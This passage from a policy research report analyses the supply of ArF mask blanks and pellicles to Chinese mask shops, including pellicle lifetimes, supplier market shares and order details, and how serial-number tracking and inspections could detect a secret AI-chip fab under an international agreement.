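The patent attributes the damage to impurities, namely traces of metal, overlong chains that dissolve badly, and faulty molecules with leftover double bonds. The inventors calculated that a perfect Cytop molecule should not absorb 193 nm light, but a real film 1 µm thick absorbed about 0.5% of it. After they pumped the solution through an electrically charged filter for ten days, they could no longer detect sodium or calcium, and the film survived about one and a half times as much light.

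The laser seems to leave the remaining polymer unchanged. Sakurai and colleagues found that it etches the film's surface, making the film thinner and rougher without altering its chemistry. Miyazaki, Uematsu and Ogawa (1999), in *Impact of pellicle damage on patterning characteristics in ArF lithography*, also found that pellicles in air became thinner while their optical constants did not change.

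Thinning moves the film away from its best thickness. For a film with a refractive index of 1.4, losing 5 nm lowers the transmission of light passing straight through by about 0.6%. Miyazaki and colleagues estimated that a 1% change in transmission shifts the width of a printed line by 0.6 nm, so a 5 nm loss would change the width by a little under 0.4 nm. The scanner could compensate for an even loss by raising the dose, but the film thins fastest where the mask lets through the most light, and light crossing the film at an angle loses a different amount. Miyazaki and colleagues confirmed in simulations and experiments that the resulting distortion affects printing.

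The mask can also get dirty underneath an intact pellicle. Under 193 nm light, traces of cleaning acid and ammonia form crystals of ammonium sulphate, called haze, on the mask pattern itself, where they are in focus. *Photomask lifetime issues in ArF lithography* (Eschbach, Coon and colleagues, 2005) reports that organic contaminants form as well. The paper uses laser tests to rank the possible causes, including vapours from mask storage boxes and from pellicles.

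To remove haze, the mask shop has to take off the pellicle, which it can't reuse, and dissolve the leftover adhesive. It then cleans and inspects the mask and mounts a new pellicle. A mask that prints for years may go through several pellicles, some replaced because the pellicle film wore out and others because the mask got dirty. The shop can't repeat this indefinitely, since each cleaning removes a little of the mask's own film, which on a phase-shift mask also changes the phase.

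### How many wafers one pellicle lasts

How long a pellicle lasts depends on how much light passes through it for each wafer. The lens concentrates light from 16 cm² of mask onto 1 cm² of wafer, so a dose of 30 mJ/cm² at the wafer requires about 1.9 mJ/cm² at the mask, ignoring losses in the lens. If a wafer takes 100 exposures, the pellicle receives about 0.19 J/cm² in total for that wafer.

Sakurai and colleagues estimated that their film would last for a total of 70,000 J/cm². At 0.1875 J/cm² per wafer (the unrounded figure), that gives

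70,000 ÷ 0.1875 ≈ 373,000 wafers

Their own estimate is 480,000 wafers, so they must have assumed a lower dose or fewer exposures. If losses in the lens raise the dose at the mask to 3 mJ/cm², the figure used above for the durability of mask films, the pellicle lasts about 233,000 wafers.

Results for other films are much lower. The table is for a hypothetical secret fab that prints 10,000 wafers a month of a single design with 60 ArF masks. It counts only pellicles that wear out, not the first set or those that the mask shop replaces because of haze.

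| Film | Limit, J/cm² | Wafers per pellicle | Time in use | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytop, unfiltered | 960 | About 5,100 | 2 weeks | About 1,400 |
| Cytop, filtered | 1,420 | About 7,600 | 3 weeks | About 950 |
| Upper end of the patent's most preferred range | 14,200 | About 76,000 | 7 to 8 months | About 95 |
| Film of Sakurai and colleagues | 70,000 | About 373,000 | 3 years | About 19 |

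The second and fourth rows differ by a factor of about fifty, although both date from 1999. Some of the gap may come from the definition of a worn-out film. The patent's inventors set the limit at a loss of 5 nm, and a laxer limit would give a longer life. Sakurai and colleagues had also treated their polymer with extra fluorine, which made it more resistant. Laser intensity matters too. The 1992 tests showed that damage depends on the energy of each pulse as well as on the total dose, because some damage occurs when the film absorbs two photons at once. A laboratory test that uses strong pulses to save time will therefore cause more damage per joule than use in a fab.

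Evidence from laboratories that did not sell pellicles favours the longer lives. *Damage testing of pellicles for 193-nm lithography* (Liberman, Kunz and colleagues, 1998) describes tests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with partners from Intel, IBM and the research consortium SEMATECH. The team exposed films from three suppliers to as many as 100 million pulses of 0.04 to 0.12 mJ/cm², a total of 4,000 to 12,000 J/cm². By the calculation above, that is the light from 21,000 to 64,000 wafers. Films from two suppliers met the industry's lifetime requirement, and the third supplier's did not. In 1999, Miyazaki and colleagues put the life of the latest pellicles at over a year.

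These results are all more than twenty years old, and films have probably improved since then. A 2016 patent, *Pellicle for Lithography, Pellicle-Mounted Photomask, and Exposure Treatment Method*, describes a membrane that joins layers of two fluoropolymers to better resist light below 200 nm. A secret fab would then have to replace at most a few dozen pellicles a year because of wear alone. If haze forced it to clean every mask once or twice a year, it would need another 60 to 120 pellicles.

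The fab's output therefore affects its pellicle orders less than the introduction to this section might suggest. With a durable film, a fab that doubled its production would need only about 19 more pellicles a year. Orders would reveal output clearly only if the fab's pellicles wore out quickly.

### Who makes ArF pellicles

#### Mitsui Chemicals and Asahi Kasei

Mitsui Chemicals of Japan has sold pellicles since 1984 and describes itself as the leader in the most advanced pellicles for chips. In May 2022 it agreed to buy the pellicle business that another Japanese company, Asahi Kasei, had started in 1986. Mitsui Chemicals (2022) valued the business, which had about 170 employees and a plant at Nobeoka in southern Japan, at 7.4 billion yen. Asahi Kasei was the largest maker of pellicles for display panels, and its share of the market for ArF immersion pellicles had been growing.

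Mitsui Chemicals (2023) announced that its new subsidiary, Mitsui Chemicals EMS, had taken over Asahi Kasei's pellicle business on 1 July 2023. Asahi Kasei's pellicle sales in South Korea and Taiwan were to move to Mitsui's local companies by the same date. The purchase removed one of the few independent suppliers of ArF immersion pellicles, so inspectors now have one fewer company to ask. The business could compete in the most advanced part of the DUV market but was worth less than $60 million, an amount that a government planning a secret fab could easily afford.

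#### Shin-Etsu and the market as a whole

Shin-Etsu Chemical, one of the two main suppliers of ArF blanks to China, also makes pellicles. QYResearch's *Photomask Pellicle* (2025) lists it among the leading makers, along with Mitsui, the South Korean companies FST (Fine Semitech) and S&S Tech, the American company Micro Lithography Inc. (MLI), and INKO. According to QYResearch, the three largest makers took almost 86% of revenue in 2023. The sum of squared shares, calculated as it was for blanks, is therefore at least 2,450, which counts as highly concentrated.

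That figure covers pellicles for EUV masks and display panels as well as ArF masks, and chips account for only about 74% of the market. The summary is also unreliable on technical points, since it describes makers depositing the film on the mask in a vacuum chamber. None of the makers publishes its ArF share. The revenue figures are still useful for checking a claim about FST.

#### FST

In April 2026 an analyst at Yuanta Securities forecast that FST's pellicle sales would grow 17.5% in 2026 to 130 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FST Expected to Expand EUV Segment Based on ArF Pellicle Dominance*. The article describes FST as having "unrivaled dominance in the ArF pellicle market" but does not name a country.

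The analyst probably meant that FST dominates in South Korea, where its main customers are, since it can hardly dominate the world market. FST's 130 billion won is about $94 million at the exchange rate in the sale of the Lumina Mask factory. Market Glass' *Pellicle* (2025) forecasts worldwide ArF pellicle sales of $676.4 million in 2030 after growth of 9.7% a year, which implies about $467 million in 2026. Even if FST sold nothing but ArF pellicles, its share would be around 20%. Market researchers disagree by about a fifth on the size of the whole pellicle market in 2024, but an error that large would still not give FST a dominant share. TrendForce reports that Samsung invested in FST in 2021, a year after it invested in S&S Tech.

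If FST was the third-largest maker in QYResearch's figures, with roughly a tenth of the market, Mitsui and Shin-Etsu together would have had about three-quarters. Japan's government would then have authority over most of the world's pellicle supply, as it does for ArF blanks, and South Korea's would again have authority over the second-largest share.

A secret fab's order would also be small compared with FST's sales. DUV pellicles typically sell for a few hundred thousand won each, according to Korean trade press reports cited by TrendForce. At 400,000 won, or just under $300, FST's forecast revenue equals about 325,000 pellicles. A 2024 CTT Research note, reported by The Asia Business Daily, equates 15,000 EUV pellicles with 5% of the total, which implies a similar number. A secret fab that bought 200 a year would account for less than 0.1% of FST's sales, so even a careful salesperson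 would have no reason to ask about it.

#### Micro Lithography and possible Chinese makers

MLI is a private company in California, and it is unclear how many ArF pellicles it sells. It matters to inspectors mostly because a third government, that of the United States, could demand its records. QYResearch gives INKO a Chinese name, but that does not show that the company is Chinese or that its products work at 193 nm.

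It is uncertain whether any Chinese company sells ArF pellicles. Guanshi and its Chinese rivals rely on Japanese and Korean makers, and if a good Chinese product existed, at least some of these shops would probably use it for their coarser masks.

China could probably develop ArF pellicles faster than ArF blanks. A pellicle maker needs a clean room, spin coaters, frames, adhesives and a few kilograms of polymer, and patents describe the recipe in detail. The hard part is making a film of even thickness with no particles on it, and an adhesive that gives off almost no vapour. In 1998 one of the three suppliers in the tests by Liberman and colleagues still fell short, so experience matters. But a secret fab could use a pellicle that no commercial fab would buy. If its pellicles lasted only 7,600 wafers, it would need about 950 a year, which would cost little. The main drawback would be having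 to take every mask out of service every three weeks for cleaning.

### Could a fab run without pellicles?

A fab could print with bare masks if it checked them often and cleaned off any particles. The cost depends on how often a particle lands where it ruins the chip and how many wafers the fab prints before noticing. Suppose this happens to each mask once every W wafers on average, and the fab checks each mask every N wafers. A particle arrives, on average, halfway between two checks, so each mask spoils about N ÷ (2W) of the wafers. With M masks, the share of wafers that no particle spoils is roughly

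e^(−M × N ÷ (2W))

For 60 masks, each carrying a single large AI chip, this gives:

| Wafers between checks | Good wafers if W = 10,000 | Good wafers if W = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 74% | 97% |
| 500 | 22% | 86% |

Both values of W are guesses, and the true rate would depend on how clean the fab and its scanners are. The table shows that losses from using a bare mask are tolerable if the fab checks the mask after every batch of 25 wafers, but ruinous if it checks rarely in a dirty environment. Losses would be lower for smaller chips, because each mask holds several of them.

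After each batch, the fab would check a printed wafer for a flaw that repeats in the same position in every exposure, because inspecting the mask itself takes far longer than printing 25 wafers. If it found one before etching, it could strip the resist, clean the mask and print the batch again, losing scanner time instead of chips. The fab would need a wafer inspection machine that can spot very small flaws quickly, and would have to hold back each batch until the result came in.

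Frequent cleaning is the larger cost. At 10,000 wafers a month and one harmful particle every 10,000 wafers, each mask needs cleaning about once a month. If a mask could take 20 cleanings before its film drifted out of specification, the fab would replace three of its 60 masks a month, or 36 a year. It would save about $20,000 to $60,000 a year on pellicles but spend perhaps $360,000 on extra blanks. Those blanks would probably come from Hoya or Shin-Etsu, and the orders would be a little easier to see than the pellicle orders they replaced, which nobody notices.

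Haze might be less troublesome on a bare mask than under a pellicle, because no frame or adhesive releases vapours next to the pattern and the shop can clean the plate without first removing glue. But the bare mask would be exposed to vapours in the fab's air.

#### What EUV fabs have done

Chipmakers have made chips using EUV masks without pellicles. TSMC and Samsung were both using EUV scanners in production by 2019, but Mitsui Chemicals (2021) dates the first commercial production of EUV pellicles by a pellicle maker to May 2021. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet ETNews, reports that TSMC began introducing EUV pellicles in 2019, so not all EUV masks went without them. In March 2021, AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes* (2021) expected adoption to be gradual, with chipmakers accepting some loss of productivity for better yields.

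They had a reason to wait that does not apply to ArF: ordinary polymer films absorb EUV light, which crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to the reflective mask and back. Makers have had to use metal silicide membranes or, more recently, carbon nanotubes instead. According to Optics and Photonics News' *Imec and Mitsui Partner on Key EUV Lithography Component*, the nanotube version lets through more than 94% of the light. Two passes leave about 88%, compared with more than 99% for an ArF pellicle. EUV pellicles also cost more than 60 million won each, according to TrendForce, well over a hundred times the price of a DUV one.

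The EUV experience shows that skilled chipmakers can make complex processors with at least some bare masks, but a fab without EUV may find this harder. EUV scanners keep the mask in a vacuum, where fewer particles float around, and one EUV mask can replace several ArF masks. A fab that relies on multipatterning has more masks that can catch a particle, so by the formula above the same amount of dirt ruins more of its chips.

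A secret fab would therefore have little reason to give up pellicles while it could still get them. If its planners feared an agreement would cut off supplies, they could stockpile 1,000 pellicles, enough for several years at the rates above, for about $300,000. The adhesive may age in storage, but the mask shop could put fresh adhesive on the frames. Bare masks would make more sense as a stopgap, or for the coarser layers, where only larger particles print.

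## What supplier records could show about a secret fab

### One order, worked through

A secret fab making one AI processor design would need a complete mask set, which HK01 puts at 60 to 100 masks for a 5- or 3-nanometre chip. A 7-nanometre-class set made without EUV probably falls in the same range, because the chip is simpler but multipatterning adds masks. If the fab also kept a full spare set, so that a damaged mask wouldn't stop production, it would need 120 to 200 blanks. Replacing spoiled plates would take another 8 to 13 blanks at the overall yield of nearly 94% that Semiconductor Digest reported for the ten mask makers in the eBeam Initiative's 2018 survey. The finest masks probably fail more often, since most masks in the survey were coarse.

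The table compares 120 to 200 blanks with lawful Chinese demand. It starts from Jia Songtao's estimate that China uses 120,000 blanks of all kinds a month. The shares are upper limits because some masks in the set don't need ArF blanks.

| Monthly demand in China | Blanks | Share taken by the secret order |
|---|---|---|
| All blanks | 120,000 | 0.10–0.17% |
| ArF blanks, if they are 5% of the total | 6,000 | 2.0–3.3% |
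| ArF blanks, if they are 21% of the total | 25,500 | 0.5–0.8% |
| ArF blanks, if China buys 30,000 a year | 2,500 | 4.8–8.0% |

No survey supports the 5% assumption. The 21% is the ArF share of the masks Guanshi plans to make, 2,650 of 12,450 a year, but one mask shop aiming for expensive products does not represent the whole country. At 21%, China would buy about 306,000 ArF blanks a year. At $5,000 each, they would cost about 11 billion yuan, almost four times the 2.9 billion that the consultancy CIC estimates China spends on blanks of every kind. Even at 5%, ArF blanks would cost 2.6 billion yuan, nearly all of CIC's total. The last row, based on the earlier estimate of tens of thousands of ArF blanks a year, is therefore probably closest.

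The $5,000 price is a guess, but Guanshi's budget gives an upper limit. The company expects to spend 203 million yuan a year on materials, mostly blanks and pellicles, once its plant reaches full capacity. If it spent all of that on its 2,650 ArF masks, each would use about $11,000 of materials. At that price, the secret order would cost at most about $2 million, while HK01 puts the price of a finished 7-nanometre mask set at about $15 million.

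The planners could also spread the order over a year, buying 10 to 17 blanks a month. That is less than 1% of monthly ArF purchases in every row of the table, so nobody would find the fab by looking for a jump in sales.

An order for EUV blanks would stand out because the buyer has no lawful use for them, not because of its size. Forty EUV blanks would be only 0.7% of what Samsung uses in a year. According to HK01, an embargo has kept EUV blanks out of mainland China altogether, while ArF blanks have many lawful uses there.

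### Who else buys the same plates

Fabs that make 28-nanometre logic chips print their finest layers with ArF immersion scanners, mostly in single exposures. The number of these fabs in China is growing quickly. Guanshi, citing the industry association SEMI, expects China's fabs for 12-inch wafers to increase from 29 in 2024 to 71 in 2027, though not all of them will make 28-nanometre chips. Each new fab needs mask sets for its customers' designs, so a mask shop has an ordinary reason to buy several hundred more ArF blanks than it did the year before.

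Memory makers are better cover for a secret fab. A memory maker without EUV scanners has to multipattern its densest layers, so it needs mask blanks about as good as those for a 7-nanometre-class processor. It also makes a few designs in very large volume, as a secret fab would. A supplier that saw a customer buy a few excellent blanks for a high-output fab could reasonably conclude that the customer makes memory.

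Companies that make EUV chips also buy ArF blanks. Samsung's 4-nanometre process uses 15 or 16 EUV masks, so in a set of 60 to 100 masks, 44 to 85 are DUV. Most of these buyers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so their orders would hide a secret fab's purchases only if the fab bought through a company there.

A declared Chinese line that makes 7-nanometre-class phone processors would be the best cover, because its orders would be identical to the secret fab's. Pellicles have the same lawful buyers as mask blanks, because mask shops mount them on the masks for all these chips.

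### What the details of an order could reveal

An order for blanks specifies more than a quantity, and some of the details narrow down the possible uses.

| Detail | What a 7-nanometre-class set without EUV tends to need | Lawful orders that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Film | OMOG or special phase-shift films for the densest layers | Advanced memory, 14-nanometre logic |
| Flatness | The best grades, ideally in plates with similar height maps | Any other multipatterned chip |
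| Mix | A high share of top-grade plates | A shop that stocks top grades for several customers |
| Timing | One or two large orders, then very few | A new memory design, or a new shop's test plates |

Film type is the easiest detail to use because it appears on the invoice. An order for OMOG or a special phase-shift film points to work below 28 nm, which rules out a large share of Chinese mask shops. Film type doesn't show whether the chip is a processor or memory, and a secret fab could avoid OMOG by printing with ordinary 6% phase-shift masks.

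Flatness requirements could reveal more if the buyer asked for matching blanks. Two masks that pattern the same layer line up better if the scanner bends their plates the same way, so a buyer that wanted pairs of blanks with nearly the same height map would almost certainly be multipatterning. It could hide this from the seller by buying extra blanks, then measuring and pairing them itself.

The mix of top-grade and ordinary blanks is harder to disguise. Suppose a chip has ten dense layers. A 28-nanometre design might need ten top-grade masks for them, one per layer. A 7-nanometre-class design that uses two or three masks per layer needs 20 to 30, along with several dozen ordinary ones. But the seller sees this ratio only if the mask shop buys for one design at a time, and a busy shop buys for stock. Guanshi's suppliers will soon see its share of top-grade blanks rise for a lawful reason,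 its move to 28-nanometre masks. A shop could also hide the ratio by ordering top-grade blanks for every layer, for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars more.

These details would help an inspector who already suspected a particular buyer. If a mask shop claimed to make only 65-nanometre masks, one invoice for OMOG blanks would be a good reason to visit.

### What sellers and governments record now

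Blank makers know far more about an ArF order than governments do. They know the film, flatness, resist, batch and delivery address, and usually how the plates performed in the customer's tests. They may also be asking customers new questions about end use. HK01 reported this, along with tighter ArF allocations, but it relied on one consultant's account, gave no figures and didn't say whether anyone checks the answers.

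A mask shop's order book connects each group of masks to one design and one customer, information that blank makers lack. Guanshi explains that fabs order masks one set at a time, when a chip designer introduces or changes a product, and expect to use them on arrival. Outsiders rarely see these order books. When Guanshi answered the Shanghai exchange's questions about a share sale worth up to 700 million yuan, it identified its mask customers only by number.

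The strictest checks are on machines. Guanshi imported all the key machines on its mask line. The suppliers first examined its shareholders, staff, finances and technical ability, then sent the file to their own governments for review, and quoted a price only after approval. Delivery took 18 to 48 months. Blank makers could vet a new mask shop once in the same way, but a government review of every repeat order for 50 plates would greatly slow lawful production.

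Governments have customs records, and licence files if the goods need a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, including Japan, that agree on export controls, lists EUV blanks and finished phase-shift masks for wavelengths below 245 nm, but not unpatterned ArF blanks. A Japanese mask shop would therefore normally need a licence to send a secret fab finished ArF phase-shift masks for processors. Unless some other rule applied, a Japanese blank maker could supply the fab's own mask shop without a licence.

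#### Does Japan's reported licensing change cover blanks?

Japan reportedly tightened its export controls on ArF photoresist for wafers in 2025. The reported changes do not concern mask blanks or pellicles, but some of the affected companies also make blanks. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*, a Vietnamese news report, Japan amended its Export Trade Control Order so that advanced resists, including those for ArF and EUV, need a licence for each case, and reviews now take up to 90 days instead of 30. Li Yang, an analyst at the Shanghai broker Sinolink Securities, said about 110 Chinese chip companies face closer scrutiny.

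TrendForce's earlier article, *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), is more doubtful about resists, relaying Taiwanese press reports that the Japanese government had issued no official ban. The rumours may have started when Shin-Etsu, short of capacity for KrF resist, cut supplies to smaller Chinese fabs. Both accounts could be right, since Japan could require export licences without banning exports.

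The Japanese government's own announcements include no new control on resists, blanks or pellicles. On 25 March 2025 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced additions to the control list that included metal 3D printers, cryogenic coolers and several silicon and germanium materials. On 11 November it announced the addition of peptide synthesisers, certain alloy powders and modules containing field-programmable chips. METI's December 2025 slides list a revision for critical and emerging technologies dated 14 February 2026, which probably refers to the November additions.

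One of the March entries covers silicon oxides and substrates made from them, but it very probably does not cover the ordinary quartz plates used for masks, even though quartz is a silicon oxide. The entry closely resembles an American control from September 2024 on isotopically purified silicon and germanium, which researchers use in quantum computing. METI can also amend the separate ministerial ordinance that sets the technical limits for each entry, so the announcements alone cannot rule out a change that affects resists or blanks.

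A sale of blanks might still need a licence because of who is buying. Japan's catch-all rule requires a licence for goods outside the control list if they might help to develop weapons. METI also publishes a Foreign End User List, which grew by 87 names to 835 organisations in October 2025. Exporters need a licence to sell to anyone on it unless the goods clearly won't be used for weapons. The roughly 110 Chinese companies in Li's figure are probably not simply the new names, because the list grew by only 87.

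The same month, Japan widened its export checks for conventional military uses. Hsiao's *Japan to expand export controls on dual-use technologies from October 9* lists machine tools, integrated circuits, drones, radar, navigation and testing equipment among the affected goods, but not blanks or pellicles. The end-use questions that HK01 reports may come more from sellers' caution about these rules than from any rule specific to blanks.

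A secret fab could easily get around the catch-all rule by ordering through a mask shop that isn't on the list, because the seller would have no particular reason to suspect a weapons use. According to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters, a government advisory council argued that officials can tighten exports of goods once they discover a military use. For blanks, tightening exports later works only if the buyer needs more, and a secret fab could use the same masks for years if its chip design didn't change.

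### A reporting scheme, step by step

A scheme to find secret fabs would have to connect the seller's records with the mask shop's, then check both against the plates.

A system for tracking blanks would start with the blank maker, which would mark every ArF plate with a serial number outside the pattern area. A serial number is much easier to copy than the plate itself, so the maker could store the number with the pit and flatness measurements it already takes of high-grade plates. An inspector with similar instruments could later check whether a plate matched the measurements recorded under its number.

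Every three months, each maker would declare the plates it had sold, listing each plate's number, film, flatness grade, buyer, delivery address and date. China's purchases would take up a few tens of thousands of lines a year, which an ordinary database could handle. Resellers would have to file the same declaration when they passed a plate on.

Governments already do something similar for nuclear exports. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, they report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm. Baker counts no known major failures for the system that includes this protocol, while the weaker system before it repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The export reports are only part of the reason, since the protocol also made it much easier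 to inspect suspicious sites. There have also been only a few known attempts to cheat, and a successful one might still be undiscovered.

Chemical weapons inspectors have learned that it helps to report each item separately. For many dual-use chemicals, governments declare yearly national totals of imports and exports, and the two sides' totals for the same trade often disagree, largely because countries apply different rules about what to count. For the most dangerous chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires both governments to give notice of each transfer at least 30 days ahead and bars the recipient from passing the chemical on to a third country. Numbering each mask blank would allow the same precision without advance notice.

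Even an honest company can classify its sales inconsistently. Guanshi's reply to the Shanghai exchange lists its sales of ArF phase-shift masks as 71,200 yuan in one table and 79,000 yuan in another, although the totals for all masks agree. An inspector comparing category totals would have to investigate such a difference, but could find the misfiled masks at once by comparing serial numbers.

The mask shop would record whether each plate was still in stock, made into a mask, used for a test or scrapped. For a finished mask, it would also record which fab received it and a code for the design. Independent shops promise to protect their customers' designs, so inspectors would see only the code unless something failed to match. The shop would keep scrapped and test plates until inspectors had checked them.

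#### Reconciling the numbers

Material accounting compares the stock that should be there with the stock that is:

expected stock = opening stock + plates received − masks made − plates scrapped or used in tests

A mask shop with Guanshi's planned output of 2,650 ArF masks a year and a 94% yield would scrap about 170 blanks a year. If it starts the year with 300 blanks and receives 2,900, it should end with 300 + 2,900 − 2,650 − 170 = 380. Blanks are individually numbered, so a count of the remaining stock should match this figure exactly, whereas the same calculation for uranium or plutonium in powder or liquid form always has some measurement error.

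If the shop diverted 120 blanks, inspectors would find only 260. The obvious way to hide the gap would be to report 290 scrapped plates instead of 170, which would raise the scrap rate from 6% to about 10%. The higher rate alone wouldn't prove diversion, because a shop learning to make finer masks could easily scrap 10% of its plates. The shop therefore has to keep its scrapped plates so that inspectors can count them.

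The shop could fill the shelf with 120 substitutes carrying forged numbers. If inspectors picked ten of the 290 plates at random and checked them against the maker's measurements, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one fake. If the shop diverted only 12 plates a year, ten checks would catch a fake about half the time in any one year, and 30 checks about nine times in ten. At that pace the shop would need ten years to collect 120 plates, and ten checks a year would almost certainly expose it by then.

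#### What inspectors would look at on site

A mask shop could also supply a secret fab while keeping its plate accounts balanced, by recording the fab's masks as made for a declared customer. Inspectors would therefore have to trace some masks to the fabs listed as receiving them. If a mask had worn out, the fab would need to show the old plate.

The log of the machine that writes the patterns is another check. Mask makers reported in 2020 that masks written on multi-beam machines took about 12 hours each on average. At that rate, a secret set of 100 masks would take one machine about 1,200 hours, or 50 days. Guanshi plans to make 12,450 masks a year on five machines that could theoretically make 13,500, which leaves about 3,400 machine-hours idle each year. A secret set might fit into that idle time if it fell on the right machine, so the log would be useful only if it accounted for idle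 time as well as jobs.

Inspectors could also use a deliberately blurred image to see whether a mask carries one large chip or several small ones, without seeing the design in detail. Chip size would not reliably identify AI processors, though, because server processors and graphics chips are also large, and designers can split an AI processor into smaller chips and join them in one package.

Staff interviews would be practical because mask shops are small. Guanshi's shop employed 125 people at the end of 2025, 72 of them in production. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern as an example of visits to buyers abroad. In this American programme, officials check arms buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Japanese or Korean officials could visit mask shops on similar terms if China agreed.

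The same system could track pellicles by numbers on their frames. The accounts would be less exact, because some masks need more pellicles than others, and old frames would have to be kept with the scrapped plates. This work would be hard to justify for an item that costs a few hundred dollars, unless pellicles turned out to be the only mask supply a secret fab still had to import.

### Testing the scheme

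The scheme would work well against theft from a declared mask shop and fairly well against reuse of numbered plates. It could limit stockpiles but not stop them, and it would fail against hidden domestic production. Its success against sellers who refuse to report would depend almost entirely on Japan.

#### Diversion inside a declared mask shop

Whole-plate accounting would catch a mask shop that removed blanks, and random checks of the scrap shelf would probably catch one that falsely recorded blanks as scrap. A declared company that made masks for its own hidden line would be much harder to catch. Its mask shop could record a spare mask set for a declared phone chip while writing masks for an AI processor, and its fab could confirm that the spare had arrived.

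Inspectors would then have to find the masks in the fab's storage and look at their patterns, which would work if they could choose masks without warning. The fab might keep the real set on the hidden line and claim that it was in use on a scanner, so inspectors would also need the right to wait for its return. The scheme therefore passes this test only if inspectors have access to fabs as well as mask shops, and they would then be doing most of the work of a direct fab inspection.

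#### Reused glass plates

A company with the right equipment can reuse the high-quality quartz in a scrapped mask by stripping the film, polishing the surface and depositing a new film. Polishing removes only a few micrometres from a plate 6.35 mm thick, but it would erase shallow pits that help identify the plate. If a mask shop finds a writing error before it etches the film, it can reuse the plate without polishing by stripping the resist and applying a new coat. A dishonest shop could report that plate as scrap and then use it.

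The remedy is to close a serial number only after an inspector has watched the plate being broken or the seller has taken it back. The scheme then passes the test for numbered plates.

Mask makers worldwide deliver more than half a million masks a year, and a state could collect worn-out ArF masks made before the numbering began. It would have to polish these plates and coat them with new films. Reuse on this scale would therefore supply the glass, but the state would still need a working coating line, and coating is the harder part of making a blank.

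#### Stockpiles bought before an agreement

A government that expected an agreement could buy 1,000 ArF blanks beforehand for $5 million to $10 million, less than the price HK01 gives for one 7-nanometre mask set. That would cover five designs with full spare sets. Photoresist for wafers is harder to stockpile because high-end types keep for only three to six months, according to TrendForce. A blank's glass and film last much longer, and a mask shop can renew its resist.

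Scher and Thiergart describe how an agreement could locate AI chips by counting them at the start and then monitoring them. Inspectors could also count blanks, but only those that the owner showed them. To find the rest, they would have to go back through old sales. At 30,000 to 72,000 ArF blanks a year, five years of sellers' records would leave inspectors trying to account for 150,000 to 360,000 plates without serial numbers. An error of 0.1% would be 150 to 360 plates, enough for one or two secret orders.

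The IAEA did this kind of reconstruction in South Africa in the 1990s, when it checked the country's past production of enriched uranium against the plant's operating records. The government, which wanted to prove it had given up its nuclear weapons, helped. A state hiding a fab would have a strong reason to destroy or hide its records.

The scheme fails this test, but it would fail less badly if numbering started earlier. Blank makers could start numbering and mapping their plates now, for quality control or to stop counterfeits, without waiting for a treaty. Each year of numbering would shorten the period that a later inspector had to reconstruct. Baker's nuclear history gives some support for an early, partial start, because all the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Early numbering could also backfire, since a government that saw it begin might buy its stockpile sooner.

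#### Seller states that refuse to take part

Without Japan's declarations, the scheme would cover very little of the foreign supply of high-grade ArF blanks. If only a minor seller stayed out, the scheme could still put pressure on the secret fab if it also required declared mask shops to hold only numbered plates. Any unnumbered plate found in a declared shop would then be a violation, whoever sold it.

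Under that rule, a secret fab could not safely send unreported blanks to an existing shop. It would need a hidden mask shop, which is a much larger project than buying $2 million of plates. Guanshi's plant has a budget of 1.93 billion yuan, roughly $270 million, and 31 imported machines. A hidden shop could have fewer than five pattern-writing machines, but it would need at least one, along with machines to etch, inspect, repair and clean the masks. Foreign governments would already have reviewed the sale of most of these machines. The scheme passes this test in part, because it turns a cheap purchase into an expensive project that leaves other records.

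Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the number of sellers. TrendForce links the resist rumours of late 2025 to strained relations between Japan and China. Chinese mask shops would be asked to give a Japanese seller, and through it the Japanese government, a detailed account of who makes which chips. If officials used that information to refuse sales, buyers would learn to give answers that sound harmless. A scheme for catching secret fabs would work better if an international body held the declarations and Japan promised not to use them for its own export controls. Japan might well refuse, because it considers the information useful for its security.

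#### Domestic supply

Chinese blank makers could join the scheme on the same terms as Hoya and Shin-Etsu, numbering their plates and declaring their sales. Inspectors would visit their coating lines and compare the glass going in with the blanks coming out. Chinese output is still small, so this would take few inspectors. But a government hiding a fab would also have authority over the blank makers and could order one to run an undeclared line. Foreign sellers would have no records of those blanks to contradict the declaration.

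This is the test the scheme is most likely to fail over time. China still has to import the finest ArF blanks, so a secret fab that hadn't stockpiled them would leave some trace in a seller's accounts. Once a Chinese line can make them, inspectors would have to look for that line's purchases, mainly deposition machines, inspection machines and ArF-grade quartz. China might also keep importing pellicles for a while, but they are cheap and easy to stockpile.
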